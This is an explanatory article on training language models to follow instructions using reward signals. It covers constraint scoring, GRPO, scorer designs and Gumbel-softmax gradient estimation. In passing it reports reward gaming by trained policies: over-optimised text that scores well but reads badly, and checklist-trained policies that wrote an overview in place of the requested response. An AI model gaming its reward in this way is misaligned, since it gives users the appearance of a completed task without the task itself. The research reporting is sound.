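# Differentiable Reward Signals for Instruction Following in Text Generation

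## What does it mean for a reward to be differentiable?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After first training the model on large amounts of existing text, developers usually train it further to do what users ask. In reinforcement learning, a common method for this, the model writes responses, a scorer rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Researchers call the model under training the policy and the rating the reward. When the scorer is itself a neural network, developers can also use calculus to find the gradient, which is the rate at which the rating would change if the text changed slightly. The gradient has a separate value for every token in the response. A differentiable reward signal is a training signal that uses this gradient.

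Differentiable rewards are attractive for instruction following because a single rating for a whole response doesn't show which tokens made it fail. A response of several hundred tokens may fail because of five of them.

### Constraints that a program can check, and constraints that need judgement

Take the instruction "Explain what a mortgage is, in under 50 words, in capital letters, in a friendly tone." It consists of a task and three constraints. A few lines of code can count the words and look for lower-case letters. No such code exists for friendliness, so a person has to judge it, or a model standing in for a person. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, call requirements such as length and format hard constraints, and requirements such as style and coherence soft constraints. They write the check on a single constraint as

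$$\mathbb{I}(q,y,c)=\begin{cases}\text{Rule}(c,y) & \text{if } c \text{ is hard}\\ \text{LLM}(c,y) & \text{if } c \text{ is soft}\end{cases}$$

where $q$ is the instruction, $y$ the response and $c$ the constraint. The result is 1 if the response meets the constraint and 0 if it does not. "LLM" stands for a large language model prompted to act as a judge.

Real instructions have more constraints than this one. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,645 conversations, each with a rubric, or list of criteria, written by human experts. The single-turn instructions average 7.4 criteria. The rubric for a conversation about hiking in the Ozarks has seven, including that the response must recommend five to eight hikes, order them from shortest to longest and give times in a fixed format. Several of these criteria look simple enough to check with code, but *AdvancedIF* uses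 a judge model for all of them. Whether a constraint is treated as hard or soft therefore depends partly on how much checking code people are willing to write.

### Where the gradient stops

At each position in a response, the policy outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "A", "a" and "Sure", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The policy samples one token from these probabilities, say "A", and continues from there. When the response is complete, the scorer looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector of numbers, and computes the score from these vectors.

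Every step in this chain is smooth except the draw. Raising the logit of "a" from 1 to 1.01 raises its probability by about 0.002, but the sampled token can't change by a fraction. With the same random number, it nearly always stays "A" and very occasionally flips to "a". The token's derivative with respect to the logit is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the flip. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which multiplies the derivatives of each step, working backwards from the output. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) point out in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* that a sampling step has no well-defined gradient, so backpropagation cannot get past it. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, find the same break between a policy, which outputs probabilities, and its scorer, which receives particular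 tokens.

The score has a gradient with respect to the token embeddings, and the token probabilities have a gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. However, the step between them, sampling a discrete token, is not differentiable, so the chain rule cannot carry the gradient from the score back to the policy's parameters.

### Two meanings of "differentiable"

People who call a reward differentiable may mean only that gradient descent can train the scorer. For example, *Instructions are all you need* (2025) describes a scorer that is a yes-or-no classifier for each constraint, trained on labels that come from the instructions themselves. Nearly all learned scorers are differentiable in this sense, because nearly all of them are neural networks. This sense implies nothing about how the policy learns. A developer can freeze the trained scorer and use only its ratings, in which case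 any other source of the same ratings would work equally well.

The stricter meaning is that someone computes the gradient of the score with respect to the text and puts it to use. Text has no in-between values, so in practice this means the gradient with respect to the embeddings, written $\nabla_{e_t}R$, where $R$ is the score and $e_t$ the embedding of the token at position $t$. If $W_b$ is the embedding of some other token $b$, then putting $b$ at position $t$ would change the score by roughly

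$$\nabla_{e_t}R\cdot(W_b-e_t).$$

The estimated change in reward might be positive for replacing a lower-case word in the mortgage answer with the same word in capitals. But the estimate is a linear approximation of a nonlinear reward, so it may be inaccurate for a change as large as swapping one token for another.

This use is much rarer. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work with judge models treats the judge as a black box and keeps only its verdict, even though the judge is a language model and anyone with access to its weights can backpropagate through it.

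A hard constraint checked by code is not differentiable in either sense. The code has no parameters to train, and its output doesn't change gradually with the text. If a response must be under 50 words, for example, the check returns 1 for any length up to 49 words and 0 for anything longer. Getting a gradient for this limit requires training a network to imitate the count, which replaces an exact check with an approximate one.

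### Training on the score alone

Most training for instruction following does without the gradient of the score. The usual objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $y$ is a response sampled from it, and $R(x,y)$ is the score. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours text that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$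 sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The penalty is included because a scorer is only an approximation, and a policy that moves far enough from the reference model can produce text that scores well but reads badly, a failure known as over-optimisation.

He et al. maximise this objective using a rubric to supply the score. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) maximises the same objective but backpropagates through the scorer, so the two approaches differ in how they estimate the gradient of $J$.

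The oldest estimator is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the steps. The expected score is a sum over all possible responses of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$. Only the first factor depends on $\theta$, so only $\pi_\theta$ needs differentiating. That still leaves a sum over more responses than any computer could list. The identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ turns the sum back into an average over the policy's own samples, and since the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, the logarithm splits into one term per token:

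$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is everything in the response before position $t$. In practice one samples some responses, scores them, and moves the log-probability of every token in proportion to the score of the response that contains it. As Jang and colleagues note, this requires differentiating neither the score nor the sample. A word counter will do for $R$, and so will a human rater.

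These gradient estimates are noisy because each one depends on which responses the policy happened to produce, and because one score multiplies the terms for all the tokens in a response, good and bad. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the score reduces the noise without changing the average gradient, because probabilities always sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. The difference $R-b$ is called an advantage, and it measures how much better the response did than expected.

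Methods vary in where they get the baseline. The long-standing choice for language models, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network for the purpose, and that network has to be about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. GRPO samples $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

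$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

with $R_i$ the score of response $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of the $G$ scores. Every token in response $i$ receives the same $\hat{A}_i$. GRPO also limits how far one round of updates can usefully shift a token's probability, and it keeps the KL penalty.

### Turning several constraints into one number

GRPO needs one score per response, and a rubric with $n$ constraints yields $n$ ones and zeros. One option is to multiply them, so that a response earns 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise (all-or-nothing scoring). The other is to average them, which gives the share satisfied:

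$$R_{\text{all}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}(q,y,c_i),\qquad R_{\text{share}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}(q,y,c_i).$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the mortgage instruction.

| Response | Under 50 words | Capitals | Friendly | All-or-nothing | Share satisfied | GRPO advantage from the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | 0 | 0.67 | +0.58 |
| B | yes | no | yes | 0 | 0.67 | +0.58 |
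| C | no | yes | yes | 0 | 0.67 | +0.58 |
| D | yes | no | no | 0 | 0.33 | −1.73 |

When every response to a prompt fails under all-or-nothing scoring, every score equals the group mean, so the scores don't push the policy in any direction. This happens more often with longer rubrics. A policy that meets each constraint half the time, independently of the others, meets all of them in one response out of eight when there are three constraints, but in only one out of 128 when there are seven. With seven constraints and eight responses per prompt, about 94% of prompts would yield no successful response. Researchers call this problem reward sparsity.

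The share satisfied separates D from the rest but is the same for A, B and C, an example of reward ambiguity. The update therefore reinforces A's brusque phrasing, B's lower-case letters and C's surplus words, all with the same +0.58.

Experiments have given conflicting results on which problem does more harm. Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained three small models under each rule and tested them on seven benchmarks. Rewarding the share of criteria satisfied scored higher in 17 of the 21 comparisons, by 1.5 points or less in all but one. A study by He and colleagues found the opposite with a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. The model met every criterion in 51.4% of test conversations before training, 58.1% after training with all-or-nothing scoring and 53.6% after training with the share. Training with the share lowered its score on single-turn instructions from 60.7% to 49.8%, but beat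 all-or-nothing training by eight points on multi-turn conversations. The study reports 55.7% for an equal mix of the two rules, but the three category scores it gives for the mix average 52.8%, so one of those figures must be wrong, and the mix may have scored lowest of the three methods.

He and colleagues suggest that the strict rule performs better because the benchmark also counts only complete successes. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the results of Zhang, Yao and colleagues, who also counted only complete successes. He and colleagues also suggest that the share lets more of the judge's mistakes affect the score, which is more plausible, but they did not test it.

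*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) uses the same 16,000 training instructions and three models as Zhang, Yao and colleagues, but its results differ. All-or-nothing scoring mostly does better for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, while the share does better on four of the seven measures for Qwen3-4B. On IFEval, a benchmark whose constraints can all be checked by program, Llama-3.2-3B reached 76.2% with all-or-nothing scoring. With the share, training became unstable and the model scored 68.2%, below its starting score of 70.6%. Zhang, Yao and colleagues reported 77.6% with all-or-nothing scoring and 79.1% with the share. The two set-ups used different versions of the judge model and apparently different variants of policy gradient. If such differences can reverse the ranking, there is no general answer yet about which rule is better.

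One remedy changes the instruction and keeps the scoring rule. Zhang, Yao and colleagues take a failed response, delete the constraints it broke from the instruction, and train on the edited instruction and original response as a success. Response A, for example, becomes a perfect answer to "Explain what a mortgage is, in under 50 words, in capital letters." This raised Llama-3.2-3B's IFEval score to 83.6%, but the method still gives every token in the response the same credit.

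### Three routes to a signal for each token

Suppose response A is pleasant except for one sentence, "LOOK IT UP YOURSELF." An ideal update would lower the probability of those words and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers have tried three ways to derive such an update from a scorer.

A differentiable reward can mean one whose gradient passes through the scorer into the policy. A smooth approximation replaces the sampled token, so backpropagation can run from the score to the policy's parameters. Nel builds this approximation with Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through estimator, and the resulting gradient entirely replaces REINFORCE. The scorer has to accept mixtures of tokens and share the policy's vocabulary, which rules out word counters and most judge models from other companies. Nel tested the method on steering film reviews towards positive sentiment, which is a far simpler target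 than a rubric.

**The scorer's gradient as a set of weights.** The policy still learns by policy gradient, and the scorer's gradient only determines each token's share of the credit. Hu and colleagues run one backward pass through a frozen scorer and convert the result into positive weights that average 1 over the response, then multiply the GRPO advantage by these weights. Zhang, Lu and colleagues split a judge's verdict among the tokens by multiplying each token's gradient by its embedding. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies a related calculation to the score of a single reasoning step. The weights enter the update as fixed numbers, so no gradient passes from the scorer to the policy's parameters, though describing these methods as "using reward gradients" can suggest otherwise.

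*Rubrics to Tokens* trains a separate network, the scorer, to label tokens. The scorer reads a constraint and a response and outputs, for each token, the probability that the token bears on whether the response meets the constraint. The method multiplies these probabilities by +1 if the response meets the constraint or −1 if it breaks it, and a version of GRPO trains the text generator on the resulting token rewards. The scorer is differentiable only in the sense that it was trained by gradient descent, because the method never differentiates the score with respect to the text. The scorer can therefore work alongside a word counter, which the other two routes cannot use as a source of gradients. However, it needs token labels, which come from another language model that marks the relevant stretches of text before the scorer is trained.

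## How is a scorer of instruction following built and trained?

Most scorers of instruction following start from a pretrained language model. They differ in what they read, what they output and where their training labels come from. A scorer's design affects whether developers can take the gradient of its score with respect to the text.

### Learning from pairs of responses

Developers build a preference model by replacing a language model's next-token prediction layer with a scalar head, a small layer that converts the model's internal representation of the text into one number. The preference model takes an instruction $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a score $r(x,y)$, which can be any real number. To create the training labels, a person or another model reads two responses to the same instruction and chooses the better one.

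The loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ at $\sigma(r_a-r_b)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, give the loss for one pair as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_a-r_b),$$

where $a$ is the preferred response. If the model scores the preferred response 2 and the other 1, it predicts the choice with probability 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the other way round, the loss is 1.31.

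The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. A preference score therefore has no fixed zero, and Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) note in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that such scores are meaningful only within one prompt. GRPO can still use them because it compares responses to the same prompt. But a score of 3.2 doesn't show whether the mortgage answer was under 50 words. The labels also don't record why an annotator chose an answer. The annotator may have preferred its tone even though both answers broke the word limit.

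### Scoring one constraint at a time

A classifier for individual constraints gives a score with a definite meaning. In *Instructions are all you need*, largely the same researchers as in *Beyond the Trade-off* fine-tuned language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters for this purpose. The classifier reads a response $o$ and one constraint $c$, without the rest of the instruction. It outputs two logits, $z_1$ for "met" and $z_0$ for "not met", and the softmax function converts them into a probability:

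$$f(o,c)=\frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}}=\sigma(z_1-z_0).$$

Each training example has a label $\ell$, which is 1 if the response meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is binary cross-entropy,

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ell\log f(o,c)-(1-\ell)\log\big(1-f(o,c)\big),$$

which grows without limit as the classifier becomes confident in the wrong answer. When the researchers trained a policy, code checked the hard constraints, the classifier scored the soft ones, and the reward was the mean. A mortgage answer that is short enough, contains lower-case letters and gets 0.8 for friendliness would earn $(1+0+0.8)/3=0.6$.

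Some classifiers output a probability at every token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one kind, outcome reward models, which are trained with the same label on every token in a response rather than separate labels for individual words.

Labels for soft constraints normally require annotators, but the researchers derived theirs from how they built the instructions, so no one had to read the responses. They collected 3,000 instructions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write up to five additional constraints for each. They then turned each instruction into a series. The first version had only constraint $c_1$, the next had $c_1$ and $c_2$, and so on up to the full set. A language model answered every version, so response $o_k$ answers a prompt that includes $c_k$, while $o_{k-1}$ answers the same prompt without $c_k$. The researchers labelled $o_k$ as meeting $c_k$ and $o_{k-1}$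 as breaking it.

One of the constraints was to include a time limit in a role-play about two characters, Kathy and Sue. In the response written with this constraint, Kathy starts spreading rumours on Monday and Sue finds out by Wednesday. The response written just before it describes the same conflict without any dates. The response with dates serves as a positive example and the other as a negative example, out of 14,058 examples in total.

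The method mislabels some responses, because a model may write in a friendly tone without being asked or fail to use one when asked. To check the labels, three computer science students ranked 50 sets of five responses by how many of the five constraints each response met. Their rankings agreed with the order in which the researchers had added the constraints, with a Kendall's tau of 0.94, which means that about 97% of pairs of responses were in the same order. However, the students ranked whole responses and did not check whether each one broke the next constraint to be added.

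The researchers tested the effect of label errors more directly by annotating the training data by hand and training a second classifier on it. That classifier was right on 86.1% of held-out examples, against 85.3% for the one trained on automatic labels. Mistakes in the automatic labels therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but the classifier still misjudges about one example in seven. The researchers call the method self-supervised, which is true of the labels but not of the constraints, since GPT-4o wrote those.

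All eight policies trained with this reward improved on IFEval, by 2.6 to 21.6 percentage points. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because IFEval contains only hard constraints, for which code supplied the reward. CFBench and FollowBench are better tests because they also include soft constraints. The policies gained 1.7 to 9 points on these two benchmarks.

The researchers also compared scorers by training the same policy, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, with each of them.

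| Scorer | Agreement with human rankings (Kendall's tau) | Seconds per set of responses | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
| Preference model, 7B | 0.49 | 0.4 | 65.6 | 40.0 | 39.4 |
| Constraint classifier, 7B | 0.61 | 0.3 | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |
| QwQ-32B, one verdict per instruction | 0.73 | 35.7 | 69.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
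| QwQ-32B, one verdict per constraint | 0.75 | 37.1 | 72.5 | 46.0 | 51.1 |

The classifier beat the preference model on every measure, and training with the preference model left the policy worse on FollowBench than before. The best policy came from training with QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, as a judge of each constraint separately. When QwQ-32B gave a single verdict for the whole instruction instead, the policy scored 5.3 points lower on FollowBench, although the judge's agreement with human rankings was almost the same. Much of the classifier's advantage over the preference model may therefore come from scoring constraints separately. Its advantage over QwQ-32B is that it is more than 100 times faster.

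A probability also gives more information than a yes or no. If two responses get 0.6 and 0.9 for friendliness, GRPO can favour the friendlier one, whereas rounding would give both a 1. When Ren and colleagues replaced the probabilities with zeros and ones, the same policy's score fell from 71.7% to 69.9% on IFEval and from 49.1% to 47.1% on FollowBench.

### Reading a probability from a judge

A prompted language model can supply a similar probability without any training for the task, so this design has no labels and no loss of its own. The prompt contains the instruction, the response and a question such as "Is the tone friendly? Answer Yes or No." The developer then reads the judge's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the next token. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) defines the score as

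$$s=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}.$$

If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The judge doesn't have to generate any text, so the score changes smoothly with the embeddings of the response.

The wording of the prompt can affect such scores. *TOPReward* (2026) gives a model a video of a robot and uses the model's probability of answering "True" as the reward for completing the instruction. Putting the question in the model's usual chat format could substantially reduce performance, even though the format is unrelated to what the robot did.

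The probabilities can also be overconfident. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this on maths problems, where an answer key shows whether the judge is right. They read probabilities from a 27-billion-parameter model both from its next-token probabilities, as above, and from an output layer that their company, FuturixAI, had trained to make decisions. They corrected both with the formula $\sigma(a\cdot\text{logit}(p)+b)$, where $\text{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fitted $a$ and $b$ to 1,024 labelled responses. On responses from a policy in training, the average gap between the probability and the actual share of correct answers was then 0.141 for the next-token probabilities and 0.074 for the trained layer.

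With the trained layer as its only reward, a small model improved from 72.2% to 76.8% accuracy on a maths benchmark, compared with 76.9% from training on the answer key. A probability computed in one pass through a judge can therefore be a good enough reward, at least in maths. Calibrating a judge of friendliness in the same way would require labels from people.

### Scoring with checklists

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a judge scores each response against a list of yes-or-no questions specific to the instruction. A model can write the list from the instruction alone, but the researchers got better results by first having four small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer the instruction. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then read these answers, listed the ways a response could fail, and gave each item an importance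 weight from 0 to 100. Policies trained with these checklists met every constraint in 75.3% of FollowBench cases, compared with 72.8% for policies trained with checklists written from the instruction alone. The two kinds of checklist did equally well on InFoBench, another benchmark of detailed instructions.

The researchers made checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations. In early experiments, some policies learned to write an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly and suit its context.

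Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also acts as the judge. It scores a response on each item from 0 to 100, and the method takes the average of 25 such scores to reduce noise. For items that code can settle, such as whether the text contains three commas, a model writes a checking program. The method then averages the program's result, 0 or 100, with the judge's score. If item $i$ has weight $w_i$ and score $s_i$, the total is

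$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If the mortgage constraints had weights of 100, 100 and 50 and an answer scored 100, 0 and 80 on them, its total would be 56.

The researchers used these totals only to choose between responses. They sampled two responses to each instruction, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and marked the response with the higher total as preferred. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other and needs no scorer during training. For comparison, they also chose preferred responses with two existing preference models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

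| How the preferred response was chosen | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| ArmoRM | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The paper's title is too broad for these results. Checklists did best on the three benchmarks with explicit constraints, but Skywork did better on the two that test general requests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, with an 8.6-point lead on AlpacaEval. The most informative comparison is with the same judge model without a checklist. It lowered all five scores, so the gains must come from the checklists and not just from a strong judge.

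The scoring took about four days on eight H100 processors with 25 samples per item. With five samples it took 40 hours and did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

### Does the scorer have to be learned?

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, has no parameters to train. It counts how many sequences of one to four words a response shares with a reference answer. If $p_n$ is the share of the response's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, $c$ the length of the response and $r$ the length of the reference, then

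$$\text{BLEU}=\min\big(1,e^{1-r/c}\big)\cdot\exp\Big(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big).$$

The first factor lowers the score of responses that are shorter than the reference.

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared BLEU scores with users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. With five references written by strong models, BLEU scored the user's preferred response higher in 74.2% of about 900 cases. A preference model with 8 billion parameters agreed with the user in 76.7% of cases, and always choosing the longer response did so in 65.1%.

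They then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO, training on the 5,000 prompts where the policy's own answers scored lowest on BLEU. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 with the preference model as the reward. Random rewards gave only 35.3, so the improvement came from BLEU. The preference model had a larger lead with Qwen2.5-3B (36.2 against 33.8), and BLEU was slightly ahead with Llama-3.1-8B (32.2 against 31.6).

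But reinforcement learning may not have been necessary. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the reference answers for the same number of steps gave a score of 45.8. The four benchmarks also use a judge model to rate overall quality and don't check individual constraints, so the results may not apply to instructions like the mortgage example.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, got worse results from measures of this kind. Their alternative is PrefBERT, a learned scorer with only 150 million parameters. PrefBERT takes a reference answer and a response as input, but not the instruction, and outputs a number $\hat{r}$ between 0 and 1. Each of the 19,000 training examples has a quality rating $s$ from 1 to 5, and the loss is the squared error $\big(\hat{r}-\frac{s-1}{4}\big)^2$, averaged over the examples.

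Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately with several rewards and had GPT-4 rate the responses out of 5. The average rating rose from 3.59 before training to 3.98 with PrefBERT, but fell to 3.37 with ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap, and to 3.49 with BERTScore, which compares embeddings of the words. Four members of the team also rated responses without knowing which model wrote them, and again rated the PrefBERT-trained model higher than the models trained with these two measures. The size of its lead is unclear because its reported overall average, 3.36, is lower than its average on each of the three datasets (3.5 to 3.6). Its lead over the ROUGE-L model is 0.05 points by the overall averages and 0.35 by the dataset averages.

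Chang and colleagues also tried BERTScore, which did nearly as well as BLEU (44.2 against 45.3 in a smaller experiment), so the choice of measure doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. A likelier explanation is the quality of the references relative to the policy. Chang and colleagues mostly started from models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions and had much to learn from the references. Li and colleagues started from a model that had been, and some of their references were casual answers from Reddit. When they fine-tuned the model to imitate the references, its rating fell from 3.59 to 2.59. Rewarding overlap with those references would also train the policy towards worse answers, whereas PrefBERT can reward a good answer that uses different words.

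A scorer doesn't have to be learned if every training prompt comes with a reference better than what the policy would write. Even a strong model's answers may not be suitable as references. With references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were much longer than the policy's answers, training on BLEU raised the average only from 34.3 to 34.6.

### Which scorers can supply a gradient?

| Scorer | Gradient with respect to the text? |
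|---|---|
| Preference model | Yes |
| Constraint classifier | Yes |
| Judge's probability of "Yes" | Yes, for anyone with access to the judge's weights |
| PrefBERT | Yes, but it divides text into different tokens from the Qwen policies it trained |
| Judge that writes reasoning before its verdict | No, because it samples tokens |
| Checking program | No |
| BLEU | No, because it counts exact matches |

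If a judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, gradients cannot pass through that sampled text, just as they cannot pass through the text sampled from the policy. A developer could treat the written reasoning as fixed and differentiate the probability of the verdict that follows it. However, this gradient would omit the effect that the response has on the verdict through the reasoning, which may be most of its effect.

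The average of 25 sampled scores from 0 to 100 estimates the expected score, $\sum_{s=0}^{100}s\,P(s)$, which is a smooth function of the judge's probabilities. A developer could compute this sum and differentiate it, which is easier if the judge writes only the number, but the checklist method uses only the samples.

Some leading developers use judges that write text. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced scalar preference models with a judge that follows a rubric. For Kimi K3, Moonshot used a judge that writes a rubric and then compares responses in pairs. To use a gradient in such a system, developers would need to add a differentiable scorer or read the judge's probabilities directly.

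When a reward combines a classifier with code, only the constraints scored by the classifier have a gradient. In the mortgage example, the gradient would come only from the friendliness score. It could favour replacing "YES" with "Sure", which might sound friendlier but would break the rule about capital letters.

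## How can a gradient pass from the score back through sampled words?

Backpropagation can't pass a gradient through the random draw of a token, so developers replace the draw with a smooth approximation, at least when computing derivatives. They usually use Gumbel-softmax, normally with the straight-through estimator.

### From a random draw to a mixture of tokens

One way to draw a token is to add random noise to every logit and pick the token with the highest total. For token $i$ with logit $\ell_i$, the noise is $g_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$, where $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This noise, called Gumbel noise, makes the chance of picking each token equal to its softmax probability.

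This method separates the randomness from the logits. With the noise held fixed, the only step without a useful derivative is picking the maximum. Gumbel-softmax, which Jang and colleagues introduced, replaces that step with a softmax:

$$\tilde y_i=\frac{\exp((\ell_i+g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp((\ell_j+g_j)/\tau)}.$$

The result, $\tilde y$, is a relaxed token, which is a list of positive weights, one for each token in the vocabulary, that add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread.

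The three-token vocabulary from earlier has "A", "a" and "Sure", with logits 2, 1 and 0. If the noise is 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3, the totals are 2.1, 1.9 and −0.3, and an ordinary draw gives "A". The relaxed token depends on the temperature.

| Temperature | Weight on "A" | Weight on "a" | Weight on "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
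| 2 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

The relaxed token becomes an ordinary token as the temperature approaches zero, and its weights approach one third each as the temperature rises. At any temperature above zero, a slightly higher logit for "a" gives a slightly higher weight for "a", so the derivative exists.

### The path from logits to score and back

A relaxed token has no single embedding to look up, so a network takes the weighted average of all the embeddings instead. If $W_b$ is the scorer's embedding of token $b$, the scorer receives

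$$\tilde e_t=\sum_b\tilde y_{t,b}\,W_b$$

at position $t$. The full calculation runs as follows:

1. The policy computes the logits for position $t$.
2. Gumbel-softmax turns these logits into a relaxed token.
3. The policy looks up the relaxed token in its own embedding table and uses the result to compute the logits for position $t+1$.
4. At the end of the response, the scorer's embedding table turns every relaxed token into a vector $\tilde e_t$.
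5. The scorer computes the score $R$ from these vectors.

Every step is now smooth, so backpropagation can run through them in reverse:

$$\frac{dR}{d\theta}=\sum_t\frac{\partial R}{\partial\tilde e_t}\,\frac{\partial\tilde e_t}{\partial\tilde y_t}\,\frac{\partial\tilde y_t}{\partial\ell_t}\,\frac{d\ell_t}{d\theta}.$$

The last factor includes the influence of earlier relaxed tokens on the logits at position $t$. The gradient for an early word therefore includes both its own effect on the score and its effect on later words. The scorer's parameters stay frozen, and the update changes only the policy.

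### Real tokens forwards, mixtures backwards

A scorer learns from real text, so a vector that mixes 52% "A" with 43% "a" is unlike any input in its training. *Token Encoding for Semantic Recovery* (2026) avoids feeding such mixtures into a network that represents sentences as vectors, explaining that the output would be unreliable and would mislead the model in training. The policy has a similar problem, because it continues from its own mixtures during training but from real tokens when people use it.

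The straight-through estimator avoids both problems by using real tokens to compute the score and relaxed tokens to compute the gradient:

$$y_t^{\text{ST}}=\text{onehot}\big(\arg\max_i\tilde y_{t,i}\big)+\tilde y_t-\text{sg}(\tilde y_t).$$

"Onehot" means a list with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the others. The stop-gradient function, sg, returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. In the forward calculation, the last two terms cancel, so both networks receive the real token "A". In the backward calculation, only the middle term has a derivative, so the gradient flows as if the networks had received the mixture.

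The scorer rates the text that the policy wrote, but the gradient is that of a slightly different calculation. Research on diffusion language models, such as *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026), treats the distance between the two embeddings as a measure of the resulting error.

### What the straight-through gradient computes

A simpler version of the estimator uses the policy's probabilities $p_t$ without Gumbel noise in the backward calculation. Hu and colleagues use this version to derive token weights for GRPO, and they work out what the gradient means in an appendix to their October 2026 paper.

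Let $f_t=\nabla_{e_t}R$ be the gradient of the score at the embedding of the sampled token, and let $v_b=f_t\cdot W_b$. In the backward calculation, a small change $dp_b$ in the probability of each candidate $b$ changes the score by $\sum_b v_b\,dp_b$. The derivative of the softmax is

$$\frac{\partial p_b}{\partial\ell_j}=p_b\big(\mathbb{1}[b=j]-p_j\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[b=j]$ is 1 if $b$ and $j$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. Combining the two gives the gradient on the logit of candidate $j$:

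$$\hat g_j=\sum_b v_b\,p_b\big(\mathbb{1}[b=j]-p_j\big)=p_j\Big(v_j-\sum_b p_b v_b\Big).$$

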